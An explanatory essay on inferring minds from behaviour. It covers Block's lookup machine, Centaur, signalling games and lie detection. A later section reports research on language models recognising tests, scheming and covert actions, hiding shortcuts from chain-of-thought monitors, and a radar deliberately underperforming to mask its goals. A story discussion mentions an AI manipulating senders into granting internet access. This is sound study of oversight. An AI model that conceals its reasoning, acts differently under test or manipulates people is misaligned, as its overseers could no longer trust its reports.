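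Behaviourists also objected that nobody could test whether the super-super-spartans feel pain. Putnam answered that examining their brains could provide a test, even though observing their behaviour could not. Suppose scientists discover waves coming from human brains, find a simple code that turns the waves into English, and confirm that the result matches what people were thinking. If the same code turns a super-super-spartan's waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance is not a serious explanation. Similarly, we conclude that the sun contains cadmium because sunlight shows the spectral lines that hot cadmium produces in experiments on Earth, although nobody has gone there to check.

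Putnam accepted that later evidence might overturn the conclusion. For example, the scientists could find a second set of waves, absent in humans, that decode into jokes about how well the first set is fooling the scientists. His method also works best for brains like ours, because we have less reason to expect the same code to apply as an agent's brain becomes less like a human one.

### A machine that looks up its replies

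People can hide their pain, but it is harder to imagine anyone perfectly faking intelligence. Block points out that a being that could always pretend to reason well would seem to need to reason well to do so. He therefore described a machine that gives sensible replies to everything without reasoning.

Block's machine takes a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it for an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

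1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

The replies are sensible whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down for exactly this conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other.

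Block thinks that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be mere prejudice to deny that they were intelligent just because their brains processed information differently from ours. He claims only that producing sensible replies by looking them up does not count as intelligence. He also extends the argument beyond conversation. A robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots can receive only a finite number of different visual inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each one.

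The machine is awkward for Dennett as well as for behaviourists. The easiest way to predict its replies is to treat it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and her memories of her nephew, so by his standard it seems to have those beliefs. Dennett rejected similar examples by denying that anything could act like a person in every way without having a mind. But Block's machine works by searching a list, and most people would find it hard to believe that this is thinking.

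### Does the machine's impossible size matter?

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A smaller machine would store just one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this machine still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. By the judge's sixth sentence there are already 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

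This does not affect Block's argument about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. An imaginary example is enough to show that such a machine is not a contradiction.

The list's size matters to an observer, however, because nothing in our universe could hold all of it. A machine that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject must therefore use a method that needs less storage. Centaur's developers built it on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. That is far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10¹⁵ opening sentences, so the model must apply what it has stored to new sentences. So the observer has learned something about how the machine works inside from its behaviour and a little physics, though this doesn't show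 that the model reasons as people do.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. A defender of the Turing test might therefore define intelligence as giving sensible replies without such a search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because the definition now depends on how the machine produces its replies. He adds that some machines could meet this definition without thinking, such as a computer that predicts a philosopher's typing by calculating the motion of every particle in the philosopher's body. This example is less convincing than the list. A simulation that detailed would contain something corresponding to each step of the philosopher's reasoning, and many people would therefore say that it was reasoning.

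Block's machine could handle unusual messages, because its programmers have prepared for every message that anyone could type. They could prepare it for questions about this morning's news by giving it the character of a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. The machine would fail in a conversation longer than an hour, but Block replies that the programmers could prepare for any length we choose, and that nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years either.

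### What buttons and lamps can show

The mathematician Edward Moore worked out in 1956 how much an observer can learn from the inputs and outputs of a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine's present state determines its output, and the present state and the input together determine the next state. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs from both.

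Two sealed boxes each have a button and a lamp that switches on or off at every press. Box A keeps track only of whether the number of presses is even or odd. Box B counts presses from 0 to 3 and then starts again.

| Presses | Lamp on both boxes | State of box A | State of box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Even | 0 |
| 1 | On | Odd | 1 |
| 2 | Off | Even | 2 |
| 3 | On | Odd | 3 |
| 4 | Off | Even | 0 |

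Box A has two states and box B has four, but no sequence of presses can tell them apart. In box B, states 0 and 2 are equivalent, as are states 1 and 3, and merging each pair gives box A. Moore proved that, for any machine that can get from any of its states to any other, there is only one smallest machine with the same behaviour, apart from the names of its states. Complete knowledge of such a machine's behaviour therefore identifies the smallest machine that behaves that way, but does not show whether the real one has extra states that make no difference to its outputs.

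Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. If the lamp on a box C alternated for a thousand presses and then stayed off, someone who stopped after a thousand presses could not distinguish it from box A. The observer can overcome this by assuming a limit on the number of states. A box with n states must return to an earlier state within n presses, and it repeats itself from then on. So if its lamp has alternated for n presses, it will alternate forever. Box C has 1,001 states, and its lamp first breaks the pattern at press 1,001.

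Block's machine is like a huge version of box B. It has a separate state for every possible conversation so far, even when two conversations require the same replies from then on. Moore's theorem doesn't settle whether such differences matter to having a mind, so Block can say that a difference like the one between states 0 and 2 is mental, and a behaviourist can deny it.

Two agents that normally behave identically can behave differently when they develop faults. If box B wears out so that its lamp no longer lights in state 3, the lamp will light on only one press in four, and the observer will know that the box has more than two states. Damage to Block's machine might likewise ruin one reply in one conversation, whereas a person with a brain injury usually loses a more general ability. Such faults can distinguish the agents, but they do so by changing the agents' insides, not just their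 surroundings.

### Does Centaur model thinking or only choices?

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by training Llama to predict participants' choices from written accounts of their sessions. They tested it on people left out of the training, then on experiments increasingly unlike those in its training. They measured the probability each model gave to the choice a person actually made. Their scores convert into the following typical probabilities (geometric means).

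| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it. When it played a gambling task by itself, its average score was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. In economic games, it predicted human players with 64% accuracy but an artificial player with only 35%, so it had not become good at predicting behaviour in general. After training, its internal activity also predicted people's brain activity during a decision task better than it had before.

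Orr and colleagues object that Centaur does not explain how people make choices. An established theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. The method behind Centaur rules out very little, since a network of this kind could learn almost any regular pattern, including patterns that no human mind produces. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player is compatible with this, because the trained model is specific to people only as a result of its training data. Orr and colleagues also think the brain results may show only that Centaur and the brain both represent the task, not that they carry it out in the same way.

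Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur does a different task from the people it is compared with. In one experiment in its training data, people saw coloured shapes and pressed a button as fast as they could. Centaur instead reads descriptions of which colour appeared and whether someone pressed. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the same test, which would mean reading about 135,000 earlier trials and then filling in the blanks. Nobody has tried this, but people would probably not use the same process they use to press a button. If so, Centaur reaches the same answers by a different process.

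In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues value the collection of experiments as a resource for testing models, but in their title they make the same complaint as Orr and colleagues. Part of the dispute is about wording. An early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published paper leaves a unified theory as the next step.

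Binz and colleagues also showed how an opaque model can help find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. An easily understood rule that always weighed both the number of good ratings and the best expert's rating predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

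Centaur typically gives people's actual choice a probability of 64%, so its behaviour is not identical to theirs. Even if the match were perfect, Moore's theorem would apply, and Centaur might not think as people do. The most useful further evidence would come from human limits, such as how people's performance collapses when a list is too long to remember, since limits and errors reveal a mechanism just as a worn lamp reveals box B's extra states.

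### Unfolding a brain

Some theories of consciousness imply that two systems could behave identically even though only one of them feels anything. The best known is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. According to this theory, a network whose signals run in loops can be conscious, but one whose signals only run forwards cannot, even if it behaves identically.

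In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that such theories cannot be tested. Their "unfolding argument" starts from the mathematical fact that, for a test of fixed length, we can replace any network with loops by one without loops that behaves the same way, although the replacement may be vastly larger. Box A, for example, has a loop, because the part that stores "even" or "odd" feeds back into itself at every press. For a test of four presses, we could replace that part with a row of four parts. The first works out the lamp's state after one press and passes it to the second, which does the same for the next press, and so on. Nothing feeds back, but the lamp behaves the same way for all four presses.

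Suppose we unfold a network that reports its experiences. The new network gives the same reports, including "I see red", but integrated information theory implies that it is unconscious. Doerig and colleagues say that researchers ultimately depend on reports and other behaviour to find out when someone is conscious. If they trust the unfolded network's reports, the theory is false. If they don't trust them, no behaviour could count against the theory, which puts it outside science.

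Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that the argument assumes a kind of behaviourism, because it lets researchers test a theory about a system's experience only against the system's outputs. Supporters of the theory could also use Putnam's reasoning about the sun. They could test the theory on people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports we can't check.

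That answer has a weakness. In Putnam's example, we extend a law to a case where we have no reason to expect it to fail. An unfolded network, however, lacks the brain's loops, and whether those loops matter is the question in dispute. In people, the loops and the abilities they support normally occur together, so experiments on people may not show which of the two matters. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in 2021 that the same difficulty affects any theory, not just those about loops, whose predictions about experience can change while the system's reports stay the same. A theory whose predictions always follow the reports has the opposite problem, because no experiment could find a mismatch between them.

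We could tell the two networks apart by damaging them, as we could with the boxes. If we break the part that stores box A's state, the lamp fails from the next press on, but if we break the fourth part of the unfolded version, the first three presses still work. An observer could learn from this which network has loops, but would still not know whether the loops make it conscious.

### When the agent has read about feelings

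Researchers who study animals look for behavioural signs of feeling, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid harm. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have argued that such signs are poor evidence of feeling in language models. These models learn from human writing, including many descriptions of how people talk and act when they suffer, so a model may reproduce the signs from its training data whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

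Bayes' rule shows how much difference training on human text makes. Suppose an observer gives a system a 10% chance of having feelings, and thinks it would describe pain convincingly 95% of the time if it had them. If a system without feelings would do so only 1% of the time, a convincing description raises the probability of feelings to 91%. If a system without feelings but trained on human text would do so 90% of the time, the same description raises it only to 10.5%. A crab's willingness to endure a shock for a better shell can therefore be stronger evidence of feelings than a moving paragraph about pain from a system trained on human text, because the crab has never read about how creatures in pain behave.

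Orr and colleagues go further and call the idea of a conscious language model an illusion, because the models' descriptions of feelings come from literature and social media. Their argument removes a reason to believe that the models have feelings, but it doesn't show that they have none, since people also learn from others how to describe their feelings.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed training a system without any information about consciousness and then testing whether it develops ideas about consciousness by itself. If it did, it would be much less likely to have copied them from people. The test would be hard to run on a language model, because people mention their feelings throughout the text used to train it. A system that failed might also have feelings but no concepts for describing them. Developers can also train a model to say that it feels nothing. Its denials would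 then be no more informative than those of the super-super-spartans, and an observer would have to look for evidence in how the model works.

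## What changes when the agent knows it is being observed?

The owner of the near café stops the walker one morning and asks why they never come in. "Your coffee is excellent," says the walker, "but I need the exercise." The reply is evidence that the walker wants to spare the owner's feelings. It is weaker evidence that the walker likes the coffee, because someone who hated it might have said the same thing. The same words in a private diary would be better evidence of what the walker thinks of the coffee.

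An agent that knows it is being observed may act to influence what the observer concludes. Its policy can depend on whether it is being watched, so a record made while it knows it is watched shows only what it does in that situation. Bayes' rule still applies, but the likelihoods are harder to work out, because the agent's action depends on how it expects the observer to interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how different kinds of agent would act. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which each kind of agent does as well as it can given the observer's interpretation, and that interpretation is correct given what the agents do.

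### Signals that cost something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used this approach to explain why employers value degrees. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it could be evidence of ability if less able people found studying too hard for a degree to be worthwhile. Similarly, an action can be evidence of a motive if agents without that motive wouldn't find it worth doing.

In a hypothetical case, a mountain rescue charity offers paid posts that are worth 10 to any applicant. Of the applicants, 60% are devoted to rescue work and the rest are careerists who want something impressive on their CVs. On the same scale, the burden of a week of unpaid winter training is 1 for a devoted applicant and 3 for a careerist. The charity gives a post to anyone who completes the training, as long as most of those who complete it are devoted.

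| Weeks of training required | Cost to a devoted applicant | Cost to a careerist | Who trains | Chance that a trainee is devoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Everyone | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | Only the devoted | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | Nobody | No trainees |

Economists call the four-week case a separating equilibrium, because applicants with different motives behave differently. The two-week case is a pooling equilibrium, in which every applicant gives up two weeks, so the charity learns nothing about any of them.

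A costly signal reveals a motive only if people with other motives would not send it. Suppose a charity uses a week of training in the snow to tell devoted applicants from careerists. The charity needs to know how hard each kind of applicant would find the week, which is already a fact about their psychology. If some careerists love skiing and find the training no harder than the devoted do, they will train too, and the charity will mistake their love of skiing for devotion.

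### Words that cost nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that messages can also be informative when lying carries no direct penalty, but less so as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. For example, a patient's pain might be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The doctor wants to give a dose equal to the pain, while the patient wants one unit more. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual dose and the one they want.

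The patient can't credibly report an exact number. If the doctor took reports at face value, a patient with a pain of 5 would say 6. If the doctor corrected for this by subtracting one, the same patient would say 7.

A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose patients say "mild" if their pain is below 3 and "bad" if it is above 3. The doctor gives a dose at the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 for "mild" and 6.5 for "bad". A patient with a pain of exactly 3 wants a dose of 4, halfway between the two, and so doesn't mind which word to use. Patients with less pain prefer to say "mild", and those with more prefer to say "bad".

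If the patient wanted only half a unit more than the doctor, three different reports could be credible, with boundaries at about 1.3 and 4.7. If the patient wanted 2.5 units more, no report could tell the doctor anything. (These are the most informative equilibria. There is always another in which the doctor ignores whatever the patient says.)

When a patient describes their pain as "bad", how much the doctor can learn about the pain from that word depends on what the patient wants from the doctor. The doctor can't find that out just by asking more questions of the same kind. Anyone who hopes to learn about feelings by asking has this problem.

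### Moving so as to be understood

When an agent and its observer want the same thing, being watched can make the agent's behaviour more informative. In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

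*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of legibility, which in discrete steps is

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | movement up to time t) / Σ f(t)

The score is the weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement. The weights f(t) are larger at the start, so a movement scores well if it reveals the goal early.

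Suppose a robot hand is reaching for the right-hand cup of two. The cups are 20 cm apart, and the hand starts 40 cm back, midway between them. An observer expects fairly direct movements, and their odds on the right-hand cup multiply by e for every 2 cm that the hand is closer to it than to the other cup. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, then after moving 10 cm forward it is only 1.6 cm closer to that cup than to the other, and the observer gives that cup a probability of 69%. If the hand first swings out to the right, it can be 6 cm closer after moving the same distance forward, which raises the probability to 95%. The detour makes the whole movement about 7% longer.

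The detour works only because the observer expects efficiency. Someone who already knows which cup the robot is reaching for may find the detour strange, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that exaggerated motion can become less predictable as it becomes more legible. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) mentions gaze cues, lights and displays as other ways to announce a goal.

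People seem to benefit from legible motion. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an experiment in which people collaborated more fluidly with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. In a navigation study cited by *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), motion that indicated the robot's goal reduced people's planning effort. Legible motion may also improve what the robot learns, since *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that people give more informative feedback when a robot moves legibly.

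A robot usually has several intentions, and the designer has to choose which to show. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots that signal their destination with robots that signal which side they will pass on. I expect most people walking towards one to care more about the passing side.

### Teaching instead of doing

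A teacher's demonstration can also reveal more than an expert's ordinary work. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person and a robot who share a reward function that only the person knows. In their example, the robot knows that the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1, but it doesn't know either value. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

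Suppose a person knows that a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, and a robot has to infer these values from what the person makes. If the person considers only their own output, they make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot can then infer only that staples are worth more, possibly much more, so it makes 90 of them, and the total value is 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the values are close, so it makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 more, although the person's own output is worth 0.02 less.

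People adjust their behaviour in this way without being taught game theory. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2016 that people acted differently when they were showing a task than when they were just doing it. They also found that standard IRL algorithms learned better from the people who were showing the task, even though these algorithms assume ordinary behaviour.

Even cooperative people are imperfect teachers, so an observer who treats everything they do as a lesson will find meaning in details that have none. In 2019 Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that when a robot may be wrong about whether someone is teaching, interpreting their behaviour literally, rather than as a lesson, is more robust. Their experiments with human data supported this.

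### Catching liars

A liar tries to make the observer believe something false, usually by behaving as an honest person would. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. If half of all statements are lies, a statement judged to be a lie has only about a 55% chance of being one.

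In 2003, DePaulo and other researchers examined 158 possible cues to deception and found that many had little or no connection with lying. The judges might have been looking for the wrong signs, but Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded in 2011 that the weakness of the cues limits people's accuracy more than mistaken ideas about which cues to use. We would expect weak cues in a pooling equilibrium, where liars and honest people behave alike. Liars can look an interviewer in the eye, and honest people may fidget because they fear they won't be believed.

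Observers do better when they can check statements against facts. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees questioned people about a mock theft, knowing there was some evidence against each of them. Trainees who had learned to hold the evidence back until the suspect had told their story judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those without this training. Guilty suspects tended to deny things the evidence later confirmed, which helped distinguish them from innocent suspects, who had less reason to do so. The method requires evidence from outside the interview, and a liar who knows the method can prepare for it.

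### Estimating what a radar believes

Engineers have formalised this contest for machines. In 2019 Vikram Krishnamurthy and Muralidhar Rangaswamy considered a radar that takes noisy measurements of an aircraft, updates its belief about where the aircraft is, and acts on that belief. The aircraft's crew want to estimate the belief from the radar's actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this kind of problem inverse cognition.

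The crew have an advantage over most observers, because the radar's belief is about their own aircraft and they know its true course. If the aircraft turns and the beam continues along the old course, the radar evidently still believes the aircraft is on that course. For a more exact estimate of the belief, the crew can consider each series of measurements the radar might have received, work out the belief and action that would have followed, and give more weight to the series that best match what the radar did. How quickly the beam catches up also indicates how accurate the radar's sensors are. All this assumes that the crew know how the radar updates its beliefs and turns them into actions.

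The crew might also want to know the radar's utility function, meaning how it values different uses of its limited resources. They can vary their movements and see how it responds. Each response rules out utility functions under which another available response would have been better. Many usually remain, and an observer may follow Ng and Russell in preferring those under which the radar's responses are better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

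A radar that knows it is being observed can disguise its utility function. In *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), Krishnamurthy's group had the radar deliberately choose slightly worse responses, reducing its performance somewhat, so that its true utility function only just fitted the record of its behaviour. The true function is then at the edge of the set of possible ones, where an observer looking for a comfortable fit is unlikely to choose it. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) extends the method to observers with inaccurate measurements and to other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms.

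Both papers leave open what happens if the observer knows that the radar is masking. Such an observer could look near the edge, and the radar would have to allow for that. This would be a signalling game like the patient's, in which simply correcting for exaggeration leads to more exaggeration.

### Poachers who respond to patrols

An agent that isn't hiding anything may still behave differently because of what the observer does. Two poachers, Gus and Hal, choose each night between the north and south of a reserve, and the rangers spend half their nights in each. Gus values the animals in the north at 3 and those in the south at 2, but meeting a ranger would cost him 4, so on average the north is worth 1 to him and the south 0. Hal doesn't mind meeting rangers, and values the north at 1 and the south at 0. Both prefer the north by 1, so an observer couldn't tell them apart under this patrol,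 however many nights they watched. If the rangers all move north, Gus will go south and Hal will stay in the north.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games an observer who always acts the same way can't learn enough to choose a good strategy, even from unlimited data. Their algorithm varies the observer's behaviour to gather the information the observer most needs. The guaranteed maximum shortfall from the best strategy roughly halves each time the number of interactions quadruples. The guarantee assumes that the other agent responds to each patrol according to its real preferences, with some noise. That assumption could fail if Gus realised that the rangers were learning from him, because he might stay in the north for a few nights to look like Hal.

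### Tests that the subject recognises

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. The lower rate could mean that the training made o3 more honest in general, or only more careful when it suspected a test.

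Models sometimes write that they might be in a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI found that six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one evaluation, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so these figures don't show how often the suspicion arises.

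### Penalising what a model admits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble, but it is an incomplete record. According to Exame, Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later pointed out that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them, so failing to mention it doesn't always make the reasoning unfaithful.

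Training can make a model's account of its reasoning less accurate. Exame also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often invented justifications for their answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

Penalties could have a similar effect. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Someone who counts only the mentions can't tell which has happened.

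Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, and a shortcut avoids the penalty if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The model can therefore learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without knowing that anyone is reading it or intending to deceive them.

A penalty on admissions also makes silence weaker evidence that a model took no shortcut. Imagine a model that takes a shortcut in 20% of its tasks and admits to 90% of those shortcuts in its reasoning. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one is 2.4%. If the penalty lowers the admission rate to 40%, that chance rises to 13%, even though the model takes no more shortcuts than before.

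Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can keep using the written reasoning to spot problems, according to its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model (quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Penalties that don't target admissions can also make reasoning less informative. In a coin-flip task described in *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, a penalty on length made a model abbreviate so heavily that readers could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about.

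Seeing more of an agent's reasoning does not always make its violations easier to detect. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute and reported by Exame, the model GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its documentation. The reasoning may have included plausible excuses that misled the checking model. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

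## How much could an observer learn from an unknown sender's signals?

Someone who receives signals from a completely unknown sender doesn't know what the signals are about or what they are for, and can't watch the sender do anything except send. By contrast, a doctor who hears that a pain is "bad" knows what pain is, and an aircraft's crew know what a radar is for. Even Quine's linguist, who had to translate a language from scratch, could see the rabbit that the speaker saw.

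### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes this situation. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be as brilliant as Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness one at a time, about once a second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, at intervals that look regular only from Earth.

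People write down the flickering as 1s and 0s and soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32. After 16,384 bits the sequence almost repeats itself, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The flickering stops after 256 rows, so the grid contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which take about seven weeks to arrive.

After years of analysis, two theories remain: the grid is either a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space, but not the next step of any proposed automaton. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, so physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

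The physicists also guard against theories that merely fit old data. They show the first 32 rows of a grid to clever students who have never seen the rest, then check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

To learn about the senders' psychology, people need much more than this. The grids keep coming for thousands of years, until they show beings with tentacles who move objects around and make signs, apparently to teach the viewers to say "rock". People conclude that the senders aren't very bright. Evolutionary psychologists then ask how such beings could have built a technological civilisation, and settle on a history of asexual reproduction with occasional exchanges of genes and brain contents. A million years later the senders explain how to reply. People think so much faster than the senders that they can study each exchange for ages, and they eventually talk the senders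 into giving them internet access. (Whether such persuasion would work is a separate question.)

By then the observers have long recordings of the senders' actions, a theory of how minds evolve, and a two-way conversation. They also started with all of human science, as several readers pointed out in the comments.

The conclusion that the senders are stupid is less well supported than the conclusions about physics. Clever senders who knew nothing about their audience might also begin with "rock", just as adults use easy words with small children. The physicists could test their equations on the next grid, but Yudkowsky doesn't describe a comparable test of this judgement. Some of the story's more careful thinkers object to calling the flickering a message, because doing so assumes that whatever caused it has motives like ours.

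### A film of a falling rock

In the comments, readers argued about what a superhuman AI could learn about people from a film of a falling rock. Nick doubted that the AI could work out human psychology, because many alien species could just as easily have made the same film. Nick saw this, rather than the amount of data, as the difficulty.

Marcello replied by listing what the film might reveal. The rock's acceleration depends on the planet's gravity, and small departures from steady acceleration depend on the density of the air. The rock's appearance is a clue to the planet's composition. Lens flares reveal something about the camera, and the three colour channels reveal something about the film-makers' eyes. That they made a film at all suggests that they see rather than find their way by sonar. Marcello thought the AI would learn a lot about human psychology from such facts.

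Other readers were less optimistic about the list, because the film might be too coarse to show air resistance and a camera that records only red, green and blue discards most of the spectrum. Caledonian objected that Marcello was assuming an AI that already knew about planets, gravity, minerals and lenses. Marcello answered that an AI could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained the film, but accepted that nobody has enough computing power to do this.

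Nick granted that the listed facts would narrow the possibilities a little, but thought that far too many possible psychologies would remain for an observer to work out how to manipulate anyone. Creatures that breathe oxygen, see three colours and live on a planet of the same size could still have very different minds, unless evolution strongly favours particular kinds of mind.

Another reader doubted that the connection was zero. The laws of physics affect how brains can work, and the senders' choice of what to show is also evidence. This reader expected the AI to form weak hypotheses about the senders, but thought it would need more direct data, such as answers to questions, before it could manipulate them.

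### Measuring what a signal reveals

We can make this disagreement exact with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(M;S) = H(M) − H(M|S)

Here M is the sender's psychology and S is the signal. H(M) is the observer's uncertainty about M before the signal arrives, and H(M|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so an observer who considers 1,024 psychologies equally likely starts with 10 bits.

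| What the observer receives | Information about the psychology | Psychologies left |
|---|---|---|
| A film that all 1,024 would send | 0 bits | 1,024 |
| One of four films, each of which a different quarter would send | 2 bits | 256 |
| The same film, plus honest answers to eight yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities | 10 bits | 1 |

Nick first claimed, in effect, that the falling rock carries 0 bits of information about psychology. Marcello listed reasons to expect more than 0, and Nick replied that the amount is still far below 10 bits.

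If every psychology would produce the same film, even a more intelligent observer couldn't learn anything about the sender's mind from it. The Bayes factor between any two psychologies would be 1, as it was for the walker who preferred the far café and the one who didn't know about the near one. This holds however long the observer studies the film, and even if it contains billions of bits about rocks.

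Intelligence does matter when the film carries some information. With the four films in the table, a careless observer might only tell one pair from the other, which would reduce the 1,024 psychologies to 512. A careful observer would get down to 256, and nobody could get any lower. Observers who make better use of each signal also need fewer of them. Someone who rules out half of the remaining hypotheses every day can narrow a billion down to one in 30 days, while someone who rules out a quarter needs 73.

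Most of the facts on Marcello's list concern the planet. If the film depends on the senders' psychology only through the planet they live on, it can't reveal more about their psychology than the planet itself would. Suppose half of all senders live on small planets and half on large ones, and 75% of those on small planets live in groups, compared with 25% on large planets. A film that establishes for certain whether the planet is small or large gives 1 bit of information about the planet's size, but only 0.19 bits about whether the sender lives in a group.

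The senders also choose what to film. If senders who live in groups are more likely to film their families, a film of a rock is some evidence that the sender lives alone, whatever the planet is like.

Mutual information is an average, and some signals reveal much more than the average. Suppose one of the 1,024 psychologies would send a film of a funeral and all the others would send a film of a falling rock. The mutual information is only about 0.01 bits, because the observer will nearly always receive the film of the rock, but an observer who received the film of the funeral would know the sender's psychology.

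All these figures depend on the observer's prior. Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the observer considers probable. People know roughly which explanations of a walk to a café are likely because they have met enough other people. They have no such experience with an unknown sender, so they don't know how its planet is related to its psychology, or whether the right psychology is among the 1,024.

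### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky also wrote that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule and watched an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The computational physicist titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

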